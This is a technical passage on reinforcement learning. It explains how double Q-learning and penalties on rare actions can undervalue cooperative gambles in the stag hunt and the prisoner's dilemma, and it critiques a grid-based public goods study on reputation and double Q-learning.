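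These methods lower the estimated value of any action that is erratic, rarely tried or apparently lucky, whether or not it is hostile. In some games, such actions are cooperative. In the stag hunt, for example, joining the hunt is the erratic action, but it is slightly better on average than hunting hare if the other hunter goes after the stag 80% of the time. After six attempts with such a partner, an agent with a single estimator prefers joining 66% of the time. If it splits the attempts into two halves and uses the lower average, it prefers joining only 26% of the time.

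A penalty on rare actions can also reinforce an established habit of defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma example with 95 defections and five attempts at cooperation, a penalty of one standard error lowers the estimated value of cooperation about three times as much as that of defection.

Lan and colleagues showed the underlying problem in a version of the left-or-right task with eight noisy actions on the left. When the noisy rewards were positive on average, double Q-learning undervalued them so much that it settled on the wrong direction, while ordinary Q-learning found the correct one fastest. When the rewards were negative on average, double Q-learning found the correct direction fastest. The same correction can therefore steer an agent away from good gambles as well as bad ones, whether the gamble is an attack or an offer of trust.

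One study, *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, did find more cooperation with double Q-learning than with ordinary Q-learning. It simulated 40,000 players on a grid, who chose whether to contribute to common funds shared with their neighbors. The game multiplied each fund by a factor r and divided it equally. Contributing raised a player's reputation, which in some versions added directly to the player's payoff. The study compared the two methods over 30 runs of 10,000 steps, counting contributors in the last 500 steps.

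When reputations changed with behavior, double Q-learning produced clearly more cooperation than ordinary Q-learning if r was below 3, but the difference was negligible at higher values. When reputations stayed fixed, which the researchers regard as unrealistic, ordinary Q-learning sometimes produced slightly more cooperation.

The study attributes the advantage of double Q-learning to reduced overestimation, but it never compares the players' estimates with the returns they received. Its players also choose actions differently from the standard method, in which the agent acts on the average of its two tables. Here each player takes the preferred action of whichever table has the higher value, so a lucky estimate in one table can determine the choice. The way players explore may therefore account for some of the extra cooperation.

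The learning rate was 0.8, which makes an estimate about as noisy as an average of 1.5 trials. All the players were also learning at once, so their estimates could go out of date quickly. To find out whether ordinary Q-learning overvalued defection, the researchers could freeze the population at several points, force some players to contribute and others to defect, and compare the returns with both sets of estimates.
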